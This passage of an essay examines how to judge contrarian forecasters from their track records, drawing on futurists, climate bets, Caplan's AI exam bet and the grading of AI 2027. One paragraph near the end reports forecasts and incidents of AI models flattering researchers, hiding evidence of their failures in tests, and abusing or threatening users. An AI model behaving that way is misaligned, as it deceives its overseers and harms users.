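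Since none of the listed futurists did well, Luu added some better forecasters from memory. The main one was Steve Yegge, a software engineer who in 2004 made nine checkable predictions about computing. Luu scored him at 4.5 out of 9, or at 7 or 8 if roughly right predictions counted. Luu also praised memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft managers wrote in the 1990s about the future of the internet, but couldn't score them because they gave too few dates.

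Luu thinks the better forecasters differed from the others in knowing their subjects in detail and going back over their mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought that people had graded him too generously. The futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to everything, such as that technological progress always accelerates. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year annually within ten years. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

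This part of the review is much weaker than the scores, as Luu partly admits. He chose the successful forecasters because he remembered them as successful, so he was bound to find some trait they shared. Yegge's 50% also comes from only nine predictions, mostly about moderate changes in his own industry over five to ten years, so it isn't directly comparable with Kaku's 3% for claims about the whole of science. Detailed knowledge probably helps, but we can't tell from Luu's evidence how much.

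Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, had judged the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein more kindly. Based on a review of their predictions by the company Arb Research, he thought they were not infallible, but weren't "blindly casting about either". He admits there is no clear numerical standard for calling such a record fine or bad. Elsewhere he described Kurzweil's record as between "mediocre" and "fine".

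Part of the disagreement is about grading. Arb Research sorted predictions into right, wrong, and ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle category, while Luu counts near misses as wrong. If a writer had 40 predictions right, 40 wrong and 20 nearly right, Karnofsky's method would give an accuracy of 50% and Luu's would give 40%.

Karnofsky and Luu also differ over one set of ratings. Stuart Armstrong had asked volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky relied on a count of all the individual ratings, of which 12% were "true". Luu objected that this figure means little because volunteers chose which predictions to skip. He averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105, or 3%, were closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

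Luu's objection is sound, but his method is harsh. If seven of ten volunteers call a prediction true and three call it weakly false, the average is 1.9, so the prediction doesn't count as true. His averages put only 32 of the 105 predictions at "false", which leaves 70 between true and false. Neither 3% nor 12% describes that middle group well. Still, the two figures are much closer to each other than to 86%, and a judge could reasonably use 3% to 12% for bold, dated predictions by famous futurists.

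### Bets against the climate consensus

People who reject a scientific consensus also have a track record. Public bets on global warming are useful evidence of it because the two sides agreed on the measurements beforehand.

James Annan, a British climate modeller, challenged people who doubted warming to bet against him. In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, accepted a $10,000 bet. According to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017), Annan would win if 2012–2017 was warmer than 1998–2003 in US government data. The later period was clearly warmer, but the Russians did not pay. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* reports that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for $100,000 instead. According to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, by February 2021 the pair had not answered emails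 about the debt for two years.

The economist Chris Hope had better luck collecting. At a conference of climate sceptics in Cambridge in 2011, he offered to bet £1,000 that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. Ian Plimer and Sir Alan Rudge accepted, and Annan took a share in the bet too. At the time, 2015 was the hottest year on record, 0.35°C warmer than 2008. DeSmog's *Climate Science Denier Feels 'A Bit Stupid' After Losing £1K Bet* (2016) reports that Rudge admitted to feeling "a bit stupid". It says he had bet that 2015 would be more than 0.1°C cooler, but he would have lost on either set of terms. E&E News reported that Rudge had paid and that Hope had been unable to reach Plimer. *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* (dana1981, 2016) quotes Hope as saying later that year that he was £1,334 richer.

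A larger group of sceptics, about two dozen people associated with the blog NoTricksZone, pooled just over $5,000 for a charity bet that 2011–2020 would be cooler than the decade before. Eleven people took the other side, and the sceptics lost. Daily Kos' somewhat gleeful *Losing Climate Bet Will Only Reinforce Pierre Gosselin's Denial* (2020) reports that the blog's owner, Pierre Gosselin, published the result himself.

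Annan has also lost a bet. In 2008 the BBC programme *More or Less* arranged a £100 wager between him and David Whitehouse, a science journalist who advised a sceptical think tank. Whitehouse bet that the Met Office's figures would show no new record temperature by 2011, and he won, according to Net Zero Watch's *David Whitehouse Wins BBC Climate Bet*. The world was still warming, but four years of warming was not enough to guarantee a new record after an exceptionally hot year.

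The people who doubted warming won one of these five bets. Their four losses are not independent tests, because the same rise in temperature decided all of them. Bryan Caplan and Alex Tabarrok will almost certainly lose their bet with Yoram Bauman, which would be a fifth loss with the same cause. Most of the accounts of the five bets come from websites that take a side in the argument, and such sites publicise their own side's wins.

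Contrarians have also lost bets by predicting faster warming than most scientists expected. According to RealClimate, the climate modeller William Connolley repeatedly won bets against predictions that Arctic sea ice was about to collapse, mostly by extending the existing trend in a straight line. He, Annan and Brian Schmidt jointly won one such bet against the writer Joe Romm, who had expected an almost ice-free Arctic, though Romm had not yet paid.

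*Betting strategies on fluctuations in the transient response of greenhouse warming* (Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2015) gets round the shortage of real bets by working out how imaginary ones would have gone. For each year since the nineteenth century, it compares the average global temperature of the next 15 years with that of the previous 15, and counts a difference of 0.02°C or less as a draw. In the early part of the record, warming and cooling were about equally likely. From about 1940 to 1970, cooling or no change was more common. After that, a bet on warming would have won every time.

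Each year they also used five simple rules to forecast the average temperature of the next 15 years, and the closest forecast won. Two of the rules imitated people who pick whichever recent trend suits their argument. One extended the steepest cooling trend over the last 6 to 15 years, and made no forecast if there was none. The other did the same with warming.

| Forecasting rule | Years it bet | Wins |
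|---|---|---|
| The next 15 years will match the last 15 | 120 | 43 |
| The trend of the last 15 years will continue | 120 | 30 |
| The steepest recent warming will continue | 107 | 28 |
| The smoothed long-term trend will continue | 120 | 17 |
| The steepest recent cooling will continue | 73 | 2 |

The cooling rule won 2 times out of 73, which is the closest thing to a base rate for people who point to a few cool years and forecast more. The steepest-warming rule won 28 times, nearly as often as the ordinary trend, but its average error was among the largest of the five. The number of wins was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for Denrell and Fang's economists.

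As with the Simon–Ehrlich bet, the windows overlap, so the unbroken run since 1970 is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only about three separate 15-year periods. The physical explanation is stronger evidence. Risbey and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases now warm the world by about 0.01°C a year, roughly as much as natural swings typically change the temperature over 15 years. A cooler 15-year period would need an unusually large natural swing or a big volcanic eruption. They conclude that bets against warming are "largely hopeless now", and their reasons would justify that even without the list of wins.

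These bets don't test everything that climate sceptics claim. A sceptic could accept that the world will be warmer in 15 years and still argue that most scientists overestimate long-term warming or the damage it will do. Anyone judging those claims needs other evidence.

### Contrarians who were right

Some contrarians turn out to be right about something important. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini warned an audience at the International Monetary Fund that a housing bust and a severe recession were coming. One listener later recalled that he had sounded "like a madman". In AI, the bolder side won both the Olympiad bet and the bet on seven milestones.

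Roubini was right in 2006, when it mattered most, but Keohane lists three later forecasts that he got wrong, all from within six months of the 2008 crash. Roubini predicted that governments would have to close the markets for a week or two, that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009, and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. The markets stayed open, oil ended the year near $80, and the index ended it above 1,115. Keohane chose these examples to support his argument, so they don't show Roubini's overall success rate.

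A low base rate is only a starting point for judging a claim. Suppose 5% of claims like Wegener's turn out to be true, and the matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic were ten times as likely if he was right than if he was wrong. The probability that he was right then rises from 5% to 34%. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, it would rise to 84%. But the judge must use only evidence that distinguishes the claim from others in its group. Most contrarians can offer a long and fluent argument, so such an argument doesn't help separate the true claims from the 95% that are false.

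The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work suggests that one correct bold forecast is little reason to trust the same person's next one. He followed about 300 experts for many years. Cochrane (2014) quotes a *New Yorker* account of the results, according to which an expert might foresee one extreme event but almost never did so consistently. Experts who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also made a mistaken forecast about Hungary.

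### Choosing a base rate without rigging it

Any claim belongs to many groups, so a judge who wants a particular answer can usually find a group that gives it. If a programmer predicts that a new technology will transform life within ten years, someone who likes the prediction could compare it with Yegge's and start from 50%, while someone who dislikes it could compare it with Kaku's and start from 3%. The choice matters a great deal even within the narrower range from Luu's and Karnofsky's methods. If the evidence for the claim has a likelihood ratio of ten, a starting point of 3% gives a final probability of 24%, and a starting point of 12% gives 58%.

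The following steps make it harder to cheat, including by accident:

1. Describe the group before looking up any results, using only facts that people knew when they made the predictions. "Dated predictions of large social change by technology writers" is acceptable, but "predictions by visionaries" is not, because people tend to award that title afterwards.
2. Take the members from a list that somebody else made for another purpose, as Luu did with Wikipedia.
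3. Decide how to grade late, partial and vague predictions before grading any. Then report a strict score and a generous one.
4. Leave out the safe predictions, or score them separately. Kurzweil's cochlear implants are no guide to his bolder claims.
5. Count results that share a cause as one, like the four lost climate bets.
6. Use two or three reasonable groups and keep the whole range of answers. If the range is wide, the base rate is uncertain, and averaging the answers into one precise figure would hide that.

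The judge must also avoid starting from a dramatic event and asking who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that testing forecasts only on extreme events can discredit even the most skilful forecaster. In the market-test example, a judge who looked only at blockbusters would choose the analyst who foresaw 64% of them over the one who foresaw 6%, even though the second is the better forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this also rewards exaggeration. If the judge checks forecasts of disaster only after a disaster happens, false alarms don't count against the forecaster.

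Even a fair count can mislead if the world has changed. Until 1970, the most successful of Risbey and colleagues' five rules was that the next 15 years would match the last 15. It has not been the most successful since, because greenhouse gases had begun to outweigh natural ups and downs. A judge who used the full record would still rate it the best. When someone argues that the old base rate no longer applies, the judge should ask for a cause that others can measure, like the rising concentration of these gases. Almost every bold forecaster believes that this time is different, so the belief alone is no reason to drop the base rate.

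Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be here to count one that had come true. We would therefore see a success rate of zero whether such predictions were hopeless or merely unlikely to have come true so far. A judge can learn more from smaller disasters that similar forecasters have predicted, since people would have survived to record them. For example, Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s, and when they didn't come, he changed the text of his book to "1970s and 1980s".

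## Judging whether a record carries over to the new claim

Paul Ehrlich was an authority on butterflies who also forecast famines. His failed famine forecasts are a good reason to doubt his next one, but a poor reason to doubt his claims about butterflies. Most cases are harder to judge because the new claim resembles the old ones in only some ways.

The new claim may be about a different subject from the record, as it is here, or a different time horizon, as when someone with a good record on next year's inflation makes a claim about 2060. It may also predict an event far more unusual than anything in the record. Someone who has been right twenty times that nothing dramatic would happen can clearly recognise exaggeration, but nobody knows whether they would recognise a real upheaval. The method behind the record may also depend on conditions that have since changed, which is easy to miss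 because the forecaster still reasons in the same way.

Bryan Caplan's bet about AI and his exams differs from his earlier bets in several of these ways, and he wrote down his reasoning as he went.

### Caplan's exam bet with Matthew Barnett

Around the end of 2022, Alex Tabarrok assured Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. The score was fair evidence against Tabarrok's claim, but in *AI Bet!* Caplan (2023) drew a much larger conclusion. He put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more, and thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria.

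Matthew Barnett, who was about to concede his own bet against fast progress on benchmarks, took the other side. By 30 January 2029, Caplan is to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, and Tabarrok may replace that exam with an older one.

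Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. Presumably he gets his stake back along with his winnings if he wins, since otherwise he could never come out ahead. At 4% interest, $500 grows to $633 in six years, so Barnett needed a 63% chance of winning to break even, while Caplan needed 37%.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one of Caplan's readers gave it the same exam. Caplan gave it 73, which would have ranked fourth in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and gave it 66, trying to copy Caplan's strict marking. Both scores are As, since an A starts at 60, but the margin depends a good deal on the marker and the run. On the two longest questions, Barnett gave 17 points out of 40 and Caplan gave 32, though they were marking different answers.

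Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the exam, which gave model answers. Friends told him it did not. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, which had no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class, when 50 was enough for an A. One reader complained that GPT-4 had lost marks for not sharing Caplan's low opinion of a universal basic income. Losing marks for disagreeing with the grader is a hazard when one of the bettors grades the exam.

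On Bet On It, Caplan said he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an equal mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of five or more A's is 7/64, or 11%. This implies he was about 89% confident of winning. If Barnett wins, the likelihood ratio in his favour is at least 63 to 11, or 2.5 bits.

But the exams aren't independent, because a system that does well on one will probably do well on the others. Suppose Caplan had thought it equally likely that the AI of 2029 would get A's on 90% of his exams or on only 10%. He would still have expected A's on half the exams, but he should have given Barnett a 44% chance of winning. The 11% is right only for someone who was sure how good AI would be in 2029, and hardly anyone could have been sure of that.

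After the first A, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That implies roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. An undated play-money price listed beside Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gives him 7%. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement. AI has improved enormously since GPT-4, so Caplan's remaining chances lie mostly in harsh grading and the fine print. (If either man dies or can't carry out the terms, Caplan or his heirs keep Barnett's $500.)

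### Why long-run averages misled him

Caplan's habit of trusting long-run averages over the latest news works well for something like unemployment, which rises in a recession and then comes down again.

AI's exam results had no such average to return to. Barnett pointed out that ten years earlier, computers usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, so a D was part of a rapid improvement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same complaint with an analogy about people who meet a chess-playing horse and are unimpressed because it wins only three games in ten.

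Caplan also bet against a strong trend when he bet Yoram Bauman on global temperature. Two cases are not many, but they are his two clearest likely losses. His record is therefore good evidence when he says that an alarming spike will pass, but much weaker evidence when he says that a long rise will stop.

Caplan gave no list of the technologies behind his 95% figure, so nobody can check how he counted. The figure also described a different event from the one he bet on, because a technology can disappoint its investors and still pass an undergraduate exam. Even if the figure was correct, it would have supported his side only weakly. If 5% of new technologies live up to their promises, an AI that did so was certain to get the A's, and an AI that fell short commercially still had a 40% chance of getting them, Barnett's chance would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%.

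One of Caplan's readers objected more broadly that anyone who applies this base rate to every new technology will always predict failure, be right at least 95% of the time, and miss every technology that transforms the world. That's true of someone who uses only the base rate, but Caplan could have combined it with the ten-year trend.

He deserves some credit for grading the exam himself, announcing the A, and changing his mind within about three months, while he still had a bet on the other side. A judge can add this to his record as evidence of how he treats results he dislikes.

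### How strong general forecasters did on AI

Caplan is only one forecaster with one method, so superforecasters are a better test of whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI. There are many of them, and they earned the title in scored contests, mostly on political and economic questions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad even less likely than the specialists did. When the institute later checked accuracy on this and three other questions about AI test scores, it found that the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, despite their better general record. But the four outcomes share a cause, so these misses are closer to one error than to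 four independent ones.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, reaches the same ranking with newer questions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Many came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He compared each group's central estimate with what happened.

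| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average for every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
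| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

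Todd's comparison has weaknesses. He chose the questions and graded his own forecasts along with other people's. He compares central estimates and doesn't calculate Brier or logarithmic scores, so a forecaster with a wide and sensible range of uncertainty can look as wrong as a confident one. On his own formal forecasts, three results fell within his stated range and two were far above it. Most of the misses also have the same cause, a speed-up in AI progress after 2024. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That hedge was reasonable and would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

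Forecasters have also overestimated some AI results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted AI results for the end of 2025. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but the best system reached 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The superforecasters' errors fit the explanation for Caplan's. In world politics, most things change slowly and most predicted crises don't happen, so forecasters who habitually expect little change score well. The company leaders had a different advantage, since they could see their unreleased systems. That would help them forecast the next six months but would help little with 2040. They also had commercial reasons to promise a lot, and a period of unusually fast progress makes anyone who does so look like a better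 forecaster than they are.

A forecaster can be an expert in the subject an AI is tested on without knowing much about AI. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt mocked predictions that AI would do everyone's job, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Litt could judge better than almost anyone how hard such a paper is to write, but the bet also depended on how quickly AI would improve.

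### The authors of *AI 2027*

People who specialise in forecasting AI have better predicted how fast it advances. Their best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes, in short steps, how AI might automate its own research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Readers can grade its many dated predictions as the dates pass.

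The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has also done most of the grading. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each measure moved with the pace in the scenario, and concludes that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average over the predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. The project rejected that average because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it didn't want to dominate the result.

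The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. The authors also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research when they wrote. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The grade for the length of programming task that AI can handle depends on which curve is used, because the original published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed and 104% as fast as the authors' model actually implied. A judge should score the published curve and note the correction beside it.

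*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", though events ran about a month behind the scenario. If progress that should have taken five months took six, it ran at only 83% of the predicted pace. The checker also says these were the easiest predictions to verify.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the improvement may be because the AI Futures Project dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and so presumably the miss on SWE-bench. There may be good reasons to leave out old predictions when estimating the current pace, but those predictions still belong in the forecasters' track record.

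The authors were less accurate about the world around the technology. They imagined the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power, but they see no sign that it has. They expected the leading company to be secure against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees by then, and they judge that Anthropic and OpenAI are not. They call their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they think they may have picked a poor survey to measure it. The leading American companies have also stayed closer together than the scenario assumed.

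Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also forecasts fast AI progress, has a similar record. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), three of the essay's eight main predictions are on track, two are open, two are too early to grade, and one is clearly wrong. The wrong one, that freely available models would fade away, was more about competition than about what AI can do. Success at forecasting AI's abilities shouldn't earn these specialists much extra trust about governments, markets or public opinion.

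A longer record shows how hard even one-year forecasts about AI can be. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions were made without probabilities, so nobody can say whether 48% is a good result.

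The authors of *AI 2027* also kept changing their dates, so a judge has to decide which forecasts to score. Their timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened quickly. This is when Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median date |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
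| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

The middle row comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that AI programming had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland's median was still January 2030.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all say that AI better than the best human research teams will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive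 model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

That was a bad miss for a model published in August, and in the opposite direction from the miss on SWE-bench. The size of the miss is uncertain because METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Still, if the estimate is about right, the forecasters were too cautious, even though many people had called them reckless.

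A forecaster with so many published dates can point to at least one that looks good afterwards. If AI automates programming in 2027, *AI 2027* will look prescient and the forecast from the start of 2026 will look too slow. A fair judge scores every version and weights each by how long it stood. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, and the authors publish their old forecasts beside the new ones, which makes this calculation possible.

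### Three-year questions and thirty-year claims

All of these results cover a few years at most. People disagree about whether they tell us anything about claims concerning 2050 or later.

The case for using short-range records to judge long-range forecasts is that a long-range forecast usually implies something about the near future. If someone expects powerful AI in 2060 and the early steps arrive ten years ahead of their schedule, they should expect the later steps sooner too. Paul Christiano reasoned this way when he said in advance how much an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040. Short-range forecasts also reveal habits, such as overconfidence or reluctance to change one's mind, that probably affect a person's long-range forecasts. And people can get feedback on three-year questions many times in a career, but on thirty-year questions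 only once or twice.

The argument against applying a short-term record to long-term claims is that different things decide short and long questions. Suppose one economist thinks a country's output will grow by 3% a year and another thinks 5%. After three years their forecasts differ by only 6%, and after thirty by 78%. If booms and recessions typically push output 10% away from its trend, the three-year result will on average provide only about a quarter of a bit of evidence in favour of whoever is right, so the economist with the better long-run theory could easily lose the three-year comparison.

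By the same arithmetic, a short record is useful when results stay close to their trend. If output typically strayed only 3% from its trend, the three-year result would provide about 2.7 bits of evidence. AI scores have recently behaved more like this, with FrontierMath rising from 40% to 94% in about nine months. If someone's view of AI implied a score near 30% by the end of 2026, that miss is evidence against the view, not just bad luck.

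Even a well-measured pace gives imprecise dates over a long period. At 90% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted, an event due in two years would take 27 months, and at 65% it would take 37. An event due in thirty years would take 33 years at the faster pace and 46 at the slower one. Both calculations assume a constant pace, and the AI Futures Project's own forecasts show how risky that assumption is. In August 2026 the project took some comfort from three methods giving similar dates for automated programming, but by November it thought the pace had jumped.

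Whether a short-range record supports a long-range claim depends on how the claim connects to the short-range questions. The judge can ask the forecaster what people should already have seen if the claim is true, and what they should see in the next two or three years. If the forecaster names events that other views make unlikely, their short-range record on those events is good evidence about the long-range claim. If the forecaster says nothing will look unusual until 2050, success on three-year questions shows only that they are careful and honest with numbers. That is some reason to trust the forecaster, but it may be true of most rivals too.

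Track records are also harder to apply to claims of disaster because disasters are rare. Someone who gives a 5% chance to each of 100 separate events, and sees five of them happen, has some record with unlikely events, but most forecasters have nothing like this. A person who is well calibrated at 60% and 80% may still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk, and disagreements about disasters are often about that difference.

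### From the speed of AI to its economic effects and dangers

Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and he was right for decades about neural networks when most of his colleagues doubted them. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. AI has made workers more productive without eliminating the job. Hinton knew what AI might do with an image, but a forecast about employment also depends on what else radiologists do and how many scans people want when scans get cheaper.

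*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offers more systematic evidence that the speed of AI progress and its economic effects are separate subjects. The researchers surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy under each. From these answers, the researchers estimated that most of the experts' disagreement about the economy would remain even if they all agreed on how fast AI will progress.

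In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Even then, the surveyed economists expected growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050. William MacAskill wins the 2026 growth wager only if output per person rises by 15% in one year. A person could therefore accept everything that the forecasters who expect the fastest progress say about AI's abilities, and still bet against them on growth. The survey doesn't show who is right. Few economists have studied an economy in which machines can do nearly everything, so their records may not carry over to it either.

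The records so far are consistent with this separation. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output and employment by now, although many of them badly underestimated AI's test scores. They shouldn't get much credit, because "no large change yet" was the safe answer. But their mistakes about the speed of AI progress don't count heavily against their economic forecasts.

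Caplan has bet separately on how fast AI would learn and on how much it will change the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky will win $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically enough, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. A reader commenting on the original exam bet had already remarked that passing exams is not an economically useful skill. GPT-4's A's are strong evidence against Caplan's view of how fast AI would learn, but only slight evidence against his view of its economic effects.

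Claims about danger are further still from the questions in anyone's record. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgements, how likely very powerful AI is by some date and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Suppose a pessimist puts these at 90% and 60%, which makes a 54% chance of catastrophe, while a sceptic puts them at 20% and 5%, which makes 1%. If the sceptic accepts the 90% because of the pessimist's record on speed, the sceptic's total rises to 4.5%. That is a large relative increase and may well justify different policies, but more than nine-tenths of the gap between the two forecasts remains.

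The two judgements are not completely independent. Fast progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so someone who accepts the 90% may have reason to raise the 5% too. A forecaster may also have been right about speed because they understand how AI systems learn, which could help them predict how those systems will behave. But people who were right about speed disagree about the danger, which weakens that argument. By Todd's account, *AI 2027* and company leaders both have good records on speed. The leaders are still building more powerful systems, while Lifland and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, want the whole industry to pause because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

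Judging the second part of the claim requires predictions about how AI systems and their makers behave, and *AI 2027* contains a few. It predicted that in late 2025 a leading model would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear, and would sometimes hide evidence of its failures in staged tests. It also predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots abused or threatened their users. Its authors list an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it. They also expected better security at the leading company than they now see. On these two items the scenario was, if anything, too optimistic. Two doubtful items are far too few to establish a record on danger, but they are more directly relevant to it than correct forecasts about test scores.

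## Deciding how far to move towards the forecaster's view

By this stage the judge has a starting probability for the claim and an opinion of how good the forecaster is on similar questions, and must decide how much the forecaster's word should change that probability. Deference means moving towards someone's view because they hold it, apart from any arguments they give.

Bayes' rule multiplies the judge's starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the forecaster would be to make this claim if it were true than if it were false. A starting probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. A ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 49, or about 6%, and a ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 49, or about 17%. Reaching even odds takes a ratio of 49, and reaching 99% takes a ratio of 4,851.

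The judge can estimate the ratio from the forecaster's earlier contrarian claims:

ratio = odds at which the old claims came true ÷ odds that outsiders gave them

Suppose outsiders gave a forecaster's past claims an average chance of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and half of them came true, which is odds of 1 to 1. The second odds are four times the first, so if she makes a new claim that outsiders give a 2% chance, multiplying its odds by four raises that chance to about 8%. Giving the new claim a 50% chance because half her past claims came true would be a mistake, since those claims were much more likely to begin with.

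If a pundit would predict a crash in 90% of the years that have one and 80% of the years that don't, the prediction is only about 1.1 times as likely in a crash year as in any other, so hearing it should raise a 2% estimate of a crash to only about 2.2%.

### What a layperson can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone who can't follow a technical dispute could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records, which he thinks may be the best evidence of the five.

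Goldman argues that a layperson can sometimes check an expert's record, because a statement that is out of their reach at one time can be easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If someone keeps making such statements and keeps being right, a layperson can conclude that the person knows something, without learning how.

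Goldman adds that luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands. Most contrarian forecasts are only about whether something will happen, so luck could more easily explain a correct one.

Goldman admits that laypeople often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for instance, can't look up the expert witnesses. But an expert with a proven record can vouch for others. This helps contrarians less than it helps others, since the proven experts in their field usually reject their claims.

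To show how interests and biases matter, Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable report from a company's study is weak evidence because such studies nearly always produce one. The same caution applies to a forecaster who earns a living from books about a coming disaster and would probably predict one in any case.

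### Correcting a stated 99%

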